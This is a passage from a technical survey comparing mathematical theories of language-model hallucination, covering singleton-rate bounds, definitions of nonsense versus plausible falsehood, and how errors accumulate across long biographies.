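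Faulty hosting can also make a model look worse than it is. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define reasoning text as legible if a human can follow it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score the reasoning for illegibility. The average was 2.28 and no response scored above 5, where 7 or more indicates highly illegible text. The same model had often produced gibberish when another company hosted it, so that company's set-up was probably at fault. This explanation may not apply to other models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that researchers have observed illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, but that attempts to reproduce it in open models ran into difficulties.

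The evidence supports the remark by Kalai and colleagues for the answers that large products give in ordinary use, but the remark is wrong for small reasoning models at low temperature. The figures above for base models sampled from the full distribution come from a 2019 model. Better base models probably put less probability in the tail, but that is a guess about q(N).

### What researchers have called a hallucination

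Whether gibberish counts as hallucination depends on the definition, and older definitions often included it. In early research on neural machine translation, a hallucination was output, fluent or garbled, that was detached from the source sentence. In 2021, Raunak and colleagues put translations that repeat a phrase in a separate class of "oscillatory" hallucinations.

A widely used 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Kalai and colleagues cite the survey instead for the distinction between hallucinations that contradict the prompt and other kinds. Under the survey's definition, the quantity to bound would be closer to q(N ∪ E), the combined rate in the extended theorem. The match is rough because a summary can be unfaithful to its source by adding something true.

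Dictionaries define hallucination more narrowly. Merriam-Webster defines it as a plausible but false or misleading response, which is nearly the theory's definition. Cambridge defines it as false information produced by an AI and does not mention plausibility. Gibberish fits neither definition well, since it is hard to call a string of disconnected words information.

Kees van Deemter's 2024 article on the pitfalls of defining hallucination compares definitions for systems that turn data into text, and proposes to restate them in logic. This works for sentences that either follow from the data or don't, but it doesn't naturally cover a string that makes no statement. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues tried to unify earlier definitions by treating hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that becomes observable to the user. They argue that the earlier definitions differ mainly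 in which source they treat as the truth. Word salad doesn't obviously express any model of the world, so it seems to fall outside this definition too, as does a falsehood in reasoning text that the user never sees.

The preprint mentions another definition of hallucination: anything not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound still holds under this definition, because a falsehood cannot be grounded in error-free text. But the definition also covers outputs that aren't falsehoods, such as gibberish or a birthday that the model guessed correctly by luck.

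### Three readings of "plausible"

The theory is neutral in this dispute and doesn't specify what makes a string plausible. The word could mean fluent, probable under the model, or believable to a reader. None of these fits the misspelled greeting among the preprint's error examples. It is not fluent, a good language model would give it a very low probability, and it makes no claim a reader could believe. Kalai and colleagues' point that not all errors are hallucinations explains why a misspelling can be in E, but not why it belongs in a set of plausible strings, unless "plausible" covers anything recognisable as an attempt at a sensible message.

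Fluency is the easiest reading of "plausible" to check, and it would exclude most word salad. But it would admit every line of the constellation list, since a line like "49. Volans" is well formed and names a real constellation, and only the list as a whole is absurd.

In a diagram in the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness", which suggests the second reading. But probability under the model is a poor guide to whether text makes sense. In the GPT-2 experiment, greedy text had a perplexity of 1.5, compared with 12.4 for human text. A 200-token passage with the greedy text's perplexity is about 10^183 times as probable as one with the human text's. If plausible means probable, the most plausible strings include the loops. This reading also gives every model its own set X. The inequality permits that, but two models'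 error rates would then refer to different sets of outputs.

The harm a false answer does depends mostly on whether the reader believes it, which varies from reader to reader. The *Nature* article opens with three chatbots' answers to what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which might convince someone who doesn't know statistics but puzzle a statistician. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". The initials don't match, but the phrase reads smoothly enough that someone in a hurry could believe it.

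The bound is strong when the test errors are hard for the model, but these errors need not be believable to a person. Models make errors like "There are 3 L's in SPELL", which any literate reader can spot. Many people would believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Whether to leave nonsense out

The main reason to treat gibberish separately from plausible falsehoods is that readers notice it. When ChatGPT produced gibberish, users complained publicly within hours, whereas a false birthday in the right format can go unnoticed for years. The remedies also differ, because a bug fix or a better sampling rule can stop gibberish but can't supply missing facts.

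The boundary between nonsense and plausible falsehood is often gradual, but that reasoning assumes it is clear and that the reader can see it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of loops in reasoning models, finds that models start repeating ideas before they repeat words, so a text can stop making progress while every sentence still makes sense. In another borderline case, Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty on repeated tokens, and a Gemma model avoided `writeln!`, a real command in the programming language Rust, and wrote `writable!`, which does not exist. This is nonsense to a Rust programmer but a plausible falsehood to anyone else. Specialist fields are full of strings like that, and the people most likely to ask a chatbot about them are often the least able to tell that they are nonsense.

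There may be no one reading a model's reasoning text to complain about nonsense, and there is no such reader when software passes one model's output to another. A loop in the reasoning can use up the whole output before the model reaches an answer, and illegible steps don't help anyone who later checks how the model reached its conclusion.

Leaving nonsense out can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model invents a birthday for 20% of the people it is asked about, and a change to its training or settings makes it loop in half of those cases. Its rate of plausible falsehoods falls from 20% to 10%, though it gives no more correct answers and says "I don't know" no more often than before. A developer who reports only that rate would record an improvement, even though the combined rate of plausible falsehoods and nonsense is still 20%.

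## How other theories draw the line

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018), which Adam Kalai wrote with Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues before he was first author of the plausible-string theory, uses "nonsense" for any invalid output, whether false or gibberish. Other theories draw the line in different places, depending on which strings they let a model output and which of those they count as errors. Nearly all of them treat a single output as either right or wrong, and only quantities such as the error rate vary by degree.

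### Any invalid output

The 2018 paper has examples of both kinds of failure. A trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal* produced gibberish, "interest stores as Mexico and gram Brazil on market conditions". A neural network imitating Wikipedia's source text produced something closer to a plausible falsehood, a link to a page called "Vatican Oriolean Diet", and the authors could not tell without checking whether the page existed. Both outputs are invalid under the theory, provided that whoever sets the standard of validity rules out links to missing pages.

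The learner in this theory receives random samples of real text, all of them valid, and can query an oracle about whether any string it chooses is invalid. The compiler could serve as the oracle for formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, since it rejects mismatched braces, and people could judge ordinary sentences.

Hanneke and colleagues score a model on validity, the probability that its output is valid, and on coverage, which measures how much probability it gives to new samples of real text. Their coverage loss is capped, so the penalty for giving some real text zero probability is limited, which is useful when a model cannot imitate all of its training text. For example, if a corpus mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a model that has learned the style of the papers but cannot prove theorems may do best by writing only poems.

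The goal is a model that is almost always valid and covers real text nearly as well as the best always-valid model in some class. If the learner has to pick a model from that class, it may need to ask exponentially many questions about what is valid. For example, suppose real text is always "0", and every model in the class outputs "0" half of the time and a number unique to that model the other half. If only one of those other numbers is valid, the learner has to ask about them one by one until it finds the right one. A learner that may go outside the class can output "0" every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner with this freedom needs only polynomially many questions.

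Avoiding hallucinations is harder without an oracle. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) allows any sentence as an output and counts every sentence that is not a fact as a hallucination. The learner sees only truthful text and must choose between two models. In the simplest example, the training text overlaps with neither model's outputs, so the learner can only guess. However it guesses, there is a set of facts for which it will probably choose a model that is always wrong over one that is never wrong. The main theorem gives a similar result when the training text overlaps with both models' outputs. A learner that may output anything can avoid errors by reciting its training text, but it needs some prior restriction on what the facts could be to go beyond that text safely.

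### Errors that continue at a limited rate

Language generation in the limit, a model Kleinberg and Mullainathan proposed in 2024, has neither an oracle nor probabilities. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe it as a contest between a generator and an adversary. A language is an infinite set of strings, and the generator knows a collection of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the target and lists its strings one at a time, eventually including every string. After each one, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet listed. Any output outside the target language counts as an error, whether gibberish or a well-formed falsehood. The generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

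Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every countable collection, one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. This was surprising because Angluin had shown in 1980 that identifying the target language is often impossible. Generation is easier because the generator can keep to a small part of the target, though it may then miss almost all the rest. Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2025 that for many collections no generator can both avoid errors and cover the whole target. Kleinberg and Wei measure this breadth as the share of the target that the generator eventually outputs, and they achieve one half for countable collections. No higher share can be guaranteed, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the adversary's strings, which can make up the other half.

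Panigrahi and colleagues allow a generator to keep making errors forever but limit how often it makes them. Its hallucination rate is at most β if, in the long run, no more than a fraction β of its outputs are wrong. Even β = 0 allows infinitely many errors, as long as the fraction of wrong outputs approaches zero.

Their first theorem uses a branching tree to show that this makes a difference. Every node has two branches below it, and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. When the adversary lists a string from some node, the rest of that node's strings must also be in the target, so the generator can safely output one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary has just listed a node's last string. The adversary can then continue down whichever branch does not contain the guess, so the errors never stop. But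 the nodes get larger, so errors become rarer. Listing every string in the first 100 nodes on the path takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, and by then at most 2% of the outputs are wrong. After 500,500 steps at most 0.2% are wrong, and the share tends to zero.

The difference between infinitely many errors and a high rate of errors also matters in a dispute about whether hallucination is inevitable. In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues used computability theory to study a setting where each input has one correct answer and any other output is an error. They concluded that every language model makes infinitely many errors in some possible world. Suzuki and colleagues replied that the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily close to zero with enough good data and suitable training. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects to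 the definition of error because it would include "I don't know", which differs from the correct answer. In the plausible-string theory, "I don't know" is a valid output.

For higher rates, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that every β above 0 has its own collection, which a generator can handle at rate β but not at any lower rate. The construction is another tree. For β = 1/2, each node could hold 6 safe strings, which are all in the target if the path passes through the node, and 20 others, of which only 4 are. The adversary lists the 6 safe strings first. After each of the first five, the generator can output a safe string that has not come up yet. After the sixth, it has to guess. The adversary then lists 4 of the other 20 strings, avoiding any that the generator has guessed, and the next branch avoids those guesses too. The generator is wrong on 5 of its 10 turns at this node, and no strategy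 does better.

For some collections, no generator can succeed. If the candidates include every infinite set of positive integers, the adversary can always list a number larger than any that either side has named, and the generator is never right. Panigrahi and colleagues construct another collection for which a generator can eventually avoid errors, but only by covering a vanishing share of the target. Allowing more errors does not increase that share.

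A generator with a low β can also make many different errors, because the original model lets it repeat outputs. Suppose that over a million steps it outputs one correct string 999,000 times and 1,000 different wrong strings once each. Its error rate is 0.1%, but 1,000 of the 1,001 different strings it produced are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study generators that are not allowed to repeat a string, so the share of outputs that are wrong equals the share of different strings that are wrong. The hierarchy of rates still holds for these generators, though the proof requires different collections.

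The error rate in the plausible-string theory has the same property. A base model that outputs "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over thousands of false birthdays has an error rate of 1%, although nearly all of its possible outputs are false. This measure may suit a user who sees one answer at a time, but it suits someone who collects the outputs and removes duplicates, for example to build a database, less well.

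β counts wrong outputs over time, not falsehoods within one output. A string either belongs to the target language or doesn't, so the number of false statements in it makes no difference, just as in the plausible-string theory.

### Single statements and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, avoid long answers by assuming that each document contains at most one factoid, their term for a statement that is either a fact or a hallucination. One of their example sentences describes a woman's tuna sandwich, giving the restaurant, the day and her reason for choosing it. A phone keyboard might usefully predict such a sentence word by word, but most sentences like it would be false if a model made them up.

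Kalai and Vempala separate the text of a document from the information in it because of trigram models. These models are naturally well calibrated on the next word, but hallucination was never a major problem for them because they mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration on factoids. They group the factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities and compare each group's total probability under the model with its total in real text. Gibberish contains no factoids, so it fits most naturally among the documents that state nothing and is neither a fact nor a hallucination.

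With probability at least 99%, their simplest bound is

**hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,**

where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it writes. The bound requires that statements missing from the training data are all equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability, although Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with looser conditions. It is not meant for systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules without having seen them.

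Das and Srivastava simplify this framework and ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is a statement outside them. A statement outside them is also very likely to be a hallucination, because few unseen statements are true and the model has no way to find those few. If one unseen statement in a million is true, a model with an innovation of 10% will hallucinate at an average rate of at least 9.99999%. Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it keeps the model closer to its training data.

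Das and Srivastava also close a gap in the 2024 results. Without the condition on equal expected probability, Kalai and Vempala's guarantee weakens as the training data grow. With one true statement per million unseen ones, it disappears after about a million documents, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend only on how often the model innovates, not on the size of the corpus.

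This version defines truth oddly, counting as fact any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia would never contain, even if the statement is true. The notation also doesn't distinguish documents from factoids, so a gibberish string counts as a hallucination like any other.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

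In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how closely actual error rates follow the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They used IMDb records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records and had each model generate another 10,000. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated.

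The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The final rate is only half the singleton rate of 100%, but it is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. At those rates, the bound requires miscalibration of at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide and do not strictly check the inequality, so the experiment supports the direction of the relationship more than its size. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the relationship. In the published version of Miao and Kearns's paper, the initials and institutions listed for the reviewers are those of Kalai and Vempala.

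Miao and Kearns describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but they formally count every output outside the set of true statements as a hallucination. They have no separate category for malformed outputs, which their bigram models can produce because the models do not track positions in the record. Clint Eastwood, for example, both directed and starred in *Unforgiven*, so in a record of that film his name comes once before a co-star and once before a genre. A model could then begin a new record with "Clint Eastwood, Drama", putting a genre where the co-star belongs, and this would count as a hallucination. Miao and Kearns therefore measured something closer to the combined rate of nonsense and falsehoods, q(N ∪ E), than to the rate of plausible falsehoods alone.

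In an early version of the paper, Miao and Kearns also tested Google's Gemini by putting more than 1,000 invented statements in its prompt. Each statement described a meeting and contained a random sequence of letters and a random code. Hallucination again increased with the singleton rate when a few facts were repeated very often. With more even repetition, they could vary the singleton rate only between 70% and 90%, and they found no relationship in that range. Even the true statements contained gibberish, so a reader could not have judged an output's plausibility by its fluency.

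*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the bigram experiment with a cleaner design. Each statement combines one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 are true. The food always follows the person and the place always follows the food, so a bigram model that has learned only these transitions cannot produce a malformed statement. Every error is therefore a plausible falsehood, and the ratio |V|/|E| in the plausible-string theory is 2,000/23,000, or about 9%.

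Miao and Kearns then made their models deliberately miscalibrated. They counted some training records twice, which left the set of facts unchanged but made the model more confident about those records. Hallucination fell by up to 40%. When they fine-tuned language models on biographical text, repeating as little as 5% of the examples could be enough to reduce hallucination, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They conclude that removing all duplicates from training data, a common practice, may be a mistake. In the bigram models, part of the reduction could come from the models outputting the repeated records more often, which would lower the error rate even if they still produced just as many different falsehoods.

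Reducing singletons may also reduce useful new ideas. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model has almost no chance of making a discovery, because no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make more likely to be true, but not certain. If half of the frontier statements are true, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood it produces from the frontier. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, discoveries can then make up at most about 10% of its outputs. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, which they measured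 by exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff.

The frontier is the closest any of these theories comes to a scale of plausibility. It separates promising conjectures from a vast remainder of arbitrary falsehoods, which would presumably include gibberish. But the scale measures how likely a statement is to be true given the training data, and a frontier statement that turns out to be false counts as a hallucination like any other false statement.

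### Limited memory for facts

The singleton rate does not explain why models invent references to books that are mentioned many times, but memory limits might. Guo and Li treat a language model as a device that has to recognise which of many plausible claims are facts. The facts are a random selection, so the model cannot infer them and has to store them. Guo and Li calculate how much memory the model needs per fact to reach a given level of accuracy.

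*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound for a model that gives each claim a score and accepts those above some threshold. Suppose the scores carry b bits of information per fact and the model accepts every true claim. When facts are a vanishingly small share of the plausible claims, the model must also accept at least a fraction 2^−b of the false ones. With 10 bits per fact, this is about one in a thousand, so if there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model accepts nearly 1,000 falsehoods per fact. The bound applies even though the model saw every fact during training, so it does not depend on the singleton rate.

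A model can accept far fewer false claims if it also accepts fewer facts. With the same 10 bits, a model that recognises only half of the facts could in principle accept as few as one in four million false claims. Moving the threshold can make this trade, but it can't add information that the scores lack.

Xu and colleagues mention birthdays as an example of facts that are rare among plausible alternatives, but a birthday has too few alternatives for the limiting bound to apply well. Recording one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so a model with 10 bits per birthday could store them all without error. The bound is more informative about long titles or detailed claims, which have far more plausible alternatives.

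Their second model adds rules from which further facts follow. Rules and isolated facts, such as birthdays, compete for the same memory, so a model can get better at reasoning without getting better at recalling isolated facts. In small experiments on artificial relations, training on more facts that follow from rules did not necessarily help the model recognise isolated facts, and the competition affected larger models less.

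### What the plausible-string theory adds and lacks

The plausible-string theory gives a much more useful bound than the 2024 theory when a question has a moderate number of wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the third term in Kalai and Vempala's bound is 300/364, or 82%, and the bound guarantees nothing when the singleton rate is below 82%. The corresponding term in the newer singleton-rate theorem is 2/364, or about half a percent. The newer theory's general bound also needs no assumption about how truth is distributed across unseen statements, so it covers spelling and letter counting as well as arbitrary facts. None of the other theories derives a lower bound on a model's error rate from the model's score on a test of whether statements are valid.

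The plausible-string theory leaves out most of what the other theories measure. It has no separate term for breadth, and it can't express how many questions a learner needs to ask an oracle, as Hanneke and colleagues can, or whether errors become rarer as examples accumulate, which Panigrahi and colleagues study. It describes a poor model by its misclassification rate but, unlike the information-theoretic accounts, doesn't relate that rate to memory. It counts a true statement that nobody has written before as valid but has no term for its novelty. Das and Srivastava measure novelty directly, and Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate how much of what is new is true.

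| Theory | Possible outputs | What counts as an error | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Plausible strings, with nonsense as an optional third category | Any output with at least one falsehood | Probability of an error |
| Hanneke and colleagues | All strings | Anything the oracle rejects | Probability of an error, coverage |
| Kalai and Vempala | Documents with at most one factoid | A false factoid | Probability of an error, miscalibration |
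| Das and Srivastava | All strings up to a maximum length | Anything the source of the training text could not produce | Probability of an error, innovation |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Single statements | A false statement | Chance that an unseen statement is true |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | All strings in an infinite set | Any string outside the target language | Share of outputs that are wrong over time, breadth |
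| Guo and Li; Xu and colleagues | Scores for plausible claims | High confidence in a false claim | Confidence, memory per fact |

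## Applying the bound to a whole biography

A biography contains dozens of statements, and under the rule that Kalai and colleagues adopt, one falsehood makes the whole text an error. The theorem still holds, but the bound can fall almost to zero for a model that gets nine biographies in ten wrong. This happens because the model can easily reject most of the test errors, as it can with gibberish.

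### One unknown fact among five

Neither version of the paper works through a biography, but a simplified case is easy to calculate from the definitions. Suppose a biography states n facts about a person, such as birthplace, university and first employer, and each fact has C possible values. Only one of the Cⁿ possible biographies is right, and the training text always gives that one. The base model always gives the correct value for n − 1 of the facts and picks the value of the remaining fact uniformly at random. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/C to each of C biographies, all but one of which are wrong.

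With C = 10 and n = 5, there are 100,000 possible biographies, of which 99,999 are false, and the model's error rate is 90%. The threshold in the is-it-valid test is 1/99,999. Each of the ten biographies that the model might write has a probability of 1/10, far above the threshold, so the model labels those ten valid and all the others errors. Its only mistakes are the nine false biographies that it might write itself. The test presents each of these with a probability of 1/(2 × 99,999), so

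m = 9/(2 × 99,999).

The calibration gap δ is zero, because the model and the training text both give these ten biographies a total probability of 1. The middle term, |V|/|E|, is 1/99,999. The bound is therefore 9/99,999 − 1/99,999 = 8/99,999, or about 0.00008. For any C and any n of at least 2, the same steps give

**err ≥ (C − 2)/(Cⁿ − 1).**

The true error rate, 1 − 1/C, does not depend on n. But when C is 10, the bound falls about tenfold with every additional fact the model has learned.

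The test is easy because a random false biography usually gets most or all of its facts wrong. Of the 99,999 false biographies, 59,049 get all five facts wrong and 32,805 get four wrong. Only 45 contain a single error, and in 36 of those the error is about a fact the model has learned. The model cannot distinguish the remaining nine from the true biography.

We can choose the test errors freely, so we can fix this by keeping only those nine as test errors and putting the other 99,990 false biographies in the set N, which the test excludes. The threshold rises to 1/9. The model gives each of its ten biographies a probability of 1/10, just below the threshold, so it now labels everything an error, including the right biography. That makes m = 1/2. No biography is above the threshold, so δ is still zero, and the middle term is 1/9. The bound becomes 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Everything in N is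 a false biography, so there is no nonsense to subtract.

| Test errors | Number | Misclassification rate m | Lower bound on err | True err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false biographies | 99,999 | 0.0045% | 0.008% | 90% |
| All one-error responses | 45 | 10% | 17.8% | 90% |
| One-error responses that are wrong about the unknown fact | 9 | 50% | 88.9% | 90% |

The middle row shows that restricting the test to one-error responses is not enough. The model still rejects 36 of the 45 because it has learned the facts they get wrong. Fixing this requires knowing which facts the model has not learned, and the theorem allows the test to use that information. If the model has not learned two facts instead of one, the test should use the 99 biographies that are wrong only about one or both of those facts. The bound is then 1 − 1/99, compared with a true error rate of 99%. The unlearned facts differ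 from person to person, but the version of the bound with prompts allows a different set of biographies for each person.

Real biographies can also word the same facts in many ways, but this need not complicate the calculation. The theorem applies to a probability distribution over any finite set, so X can be a set of possible contents, as in this example, instead of a set of texts.

### What a single verdict hides

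Even the repaired bound can never guarantee more than one false statement per biography, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To count the errors within an answer, it helps to divide it into claims, short statements that someone can check as true or false. The error rate in the theorem is then the whole-response error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The claim error rate is the share of all claims that are false. If each claim is false with probability r, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has no errors with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The whole-response error rate is therefore

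**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,**

which approaches 1 as answers get longer.

| Claims in the answer | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 87.8% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same formula to tasks with many steps. They assume that accuracy per step is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy per step then has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. They take this as good news because a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

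The same arithmetic is a drawback when measuring hallucination. Suppose a developer halves the claim error rate from 5% to 2.5%. In answers with 100 claims, this removes half the falsehoods, but the whole-response error rate only falls from 99.4% to 92.0%.

One objection to the formula is that it treats all parts of a text alike. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest almost certain. In its model, the chance of a correct text depends mainly on the number of key tokens and their error rate. This concentration matters for predictions about very long texts, because the number of key tokens may grow more slowly than the text, but it makes little difference at a given length. If 20 key tokens among 1,000 each have a 5% error rate and the others never fail, the text is correct 36% of the time. Spreading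 the same average error rate evenly over all 1,000 tokens gives 37%. In a biography, the key tokens are presumably the names, dates and places, and a longer biography usually contains more of them. Counting claims instead of tokens already accounts for the concentration of errors in these details.

The assumption of independence matters more. Two models that write biographies of 20 claims can both average one error per biography, yet have whole-response error rates that differ tenfold. If one model makes exactly one error in every biography, its rate is 100%. If the other makes ten errors in one of every ten biographies and none in the rest, its rate is 10%.

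The average number of errors per answer is at least the whole-response error rate, since every wrong answer has at least one error. It is at most n times that rate, since an answer with n claims has at most n errors. If each answer has 20 claims and the average is one error per answer, the whole-response error rate can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

### Adding up the errors fact by fact

The expected number of errors in a biography avoids this problem. It equals the sum of each fact's probability of being wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a model gets two facts both right or both wrong. Each fact is wrong half the time, so the expected number of errors is one, the same as with a separate toss for each fact.

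One can therefore apply the singleton-rate theorem to each type of fact and add up the results, though Kalai and colleagues do not do this. For each type, the prompt is a person and the response is the value the biography gives, such as a birthplace. Suppose a biography covers 20 facts, each of a type with a singleton rate of 20%. If the correction terms are small, a base model should average at least about 20 × 0.2 = 4 errors per biography, for people drawn from the same distribution as in training. Since no biography can have more than 20 errors, at least about 20% of the biographies must contain an error. If the errors were independent, nearly 99% would.

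The correction terms can take away much of the four errors. The theorem's 99% guarantee covers a single type of fact. For all 20 bounds to hold together with that probability, each must hold with a probability of 99.95%. The general version of the theorem in Kalai and colleagues allows this but raises the constant 35 in the sampling term to about 53. With 364 wrong values for each fact and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 3.6 errors per biography with a hundred million training examples for each type of fact, but only about 1.2 with a million. The calibration gaps also add up, so a gap of one percentage point for every type of fact lowers the minimum by another 0.2 errors.

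Facts with few possible values add nothing to the guarantee. If a fact has ten possible values, nine are wrong, and the correction term of 2/9 is larger than a singleton rate of 20%. A birthplace often isn't an arbitrary fact in the theorem's sense, because a model can use someone's nationality to narrow down the options. The error rate for such a fact can therefore be lower than the singleton rate.

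#### Facts that a biography may leave out

A biography can omit a birthplace and still be correct, which weakens a bound on the whole text. If each of the five facts in the earlier example may be right or missing, there are 2⁵ = 32 valid biographies. With nine test errors, the middle term is 32/9, so the repaired bound guarantees nothing. Treating each fact separately solves the problem, because each fact then has only two valid responses, the right value and no value. The singleton-rate theorem covers this case, with an omission in place of "I don't know".

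Omissions make the four errors a larger share of the claims. The singleton rate is calculated over all training examples, including biographies that leave the fact out. If biographies state each fact only half of the time, they contain ten of the 20 facts on average, so four errors give a claim error rate of 40%, not 20%.

The guarantee also depends on the base model omitting facts about as often as the training text does. Post-training can make a model omit facts it hasn't learned, so the figure of four does not carry over to a finished chatbot.

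#### People and contexts drawn from the training text

The theorem assumes that the people in the prompts come from the same distribution as those in the training examples. In the version with dialogues, Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. That seems right if users ask about people more obscure than those in the training text. If they mostly ask about celebrities, the error rate should be lower.

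A further difficulty is that a model writing a whole biography continues its own text, including any mistakes. If the prompt for the twelfth fact includes the preceding text, the theorem takes that text from the training data, where everything is true. The sum of the bounds then gives the expected number of errors for a model that starts each fact from true text. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe this mismatch, known as exposure bias, and argue that a small early error moves the context away from anything the model was trained on and makes later errors more likely. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and their formula for the effect can't hold in general because it adds a quantity with no upper limit to a probability.

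Leaving the preceding text out of the prompt avoids the mismatch in theory. The distribution for each person then gives the probability that the model's finished biography names each possible birthplace, whatever else it contains. The theorem applies to this distribution as to any other, and err is the rate at which the model's biographies get the birthplace wrong. The difficulty moves to δ, which now compares the model's finished biographies with real ones.

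The rescaling argument still gives some reason to expect a small δ, since the training loss covers whole texts. But the adjustment is harder to make than for a short answer, because a model that writes one token at a time might have to change its first sentence to account for a fact in its tenth. The calibration results for base models cover only short answers, so they don't settle whether training achieves this adjustment.

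### Errors that lead to further errors

The addition is still valid when errors depend on each other, but the dependence affects how many errors a model makes when it continues its own text, and how many biographies contain none. The best-known early evidence of such dependence comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified the answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

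So these models stated avoidable falsehoods, apparently to stay consistent with a wrong first word. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the same happens in open-ended text but did not test it. An earlier mistake in a biography also gives less reason for a later one, because a false university does not support a false birthday in the way that a false factorisation supports the claim that a number is not prime.

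#### Biographies and other factual text

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked for such effects in biographies of 183 people by GPT-4o. They marked each fact as supported or unsupported and measured the correlation between facts at different distances. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

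They then falsified the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The share of correct facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over all later sentences it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that an isolated false date does little harm. A false profession might do more, since much of what follows in a biography depends on it.

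Longer biographies were still less accurate, with the share of false facts rising from 5.5% to 9.5% as the requested length went from 100 to 500 words. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts that it knows well. When they asked for 200 words on each of two topics instead of 400 words on one, accuracy was between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points higher. Adding text on an unrelated topic beforehand made almost no difference, so length alone was not the problem. In the formula above, r therefore increases as a model moves on to details that it knows less well, even if no error causes another.

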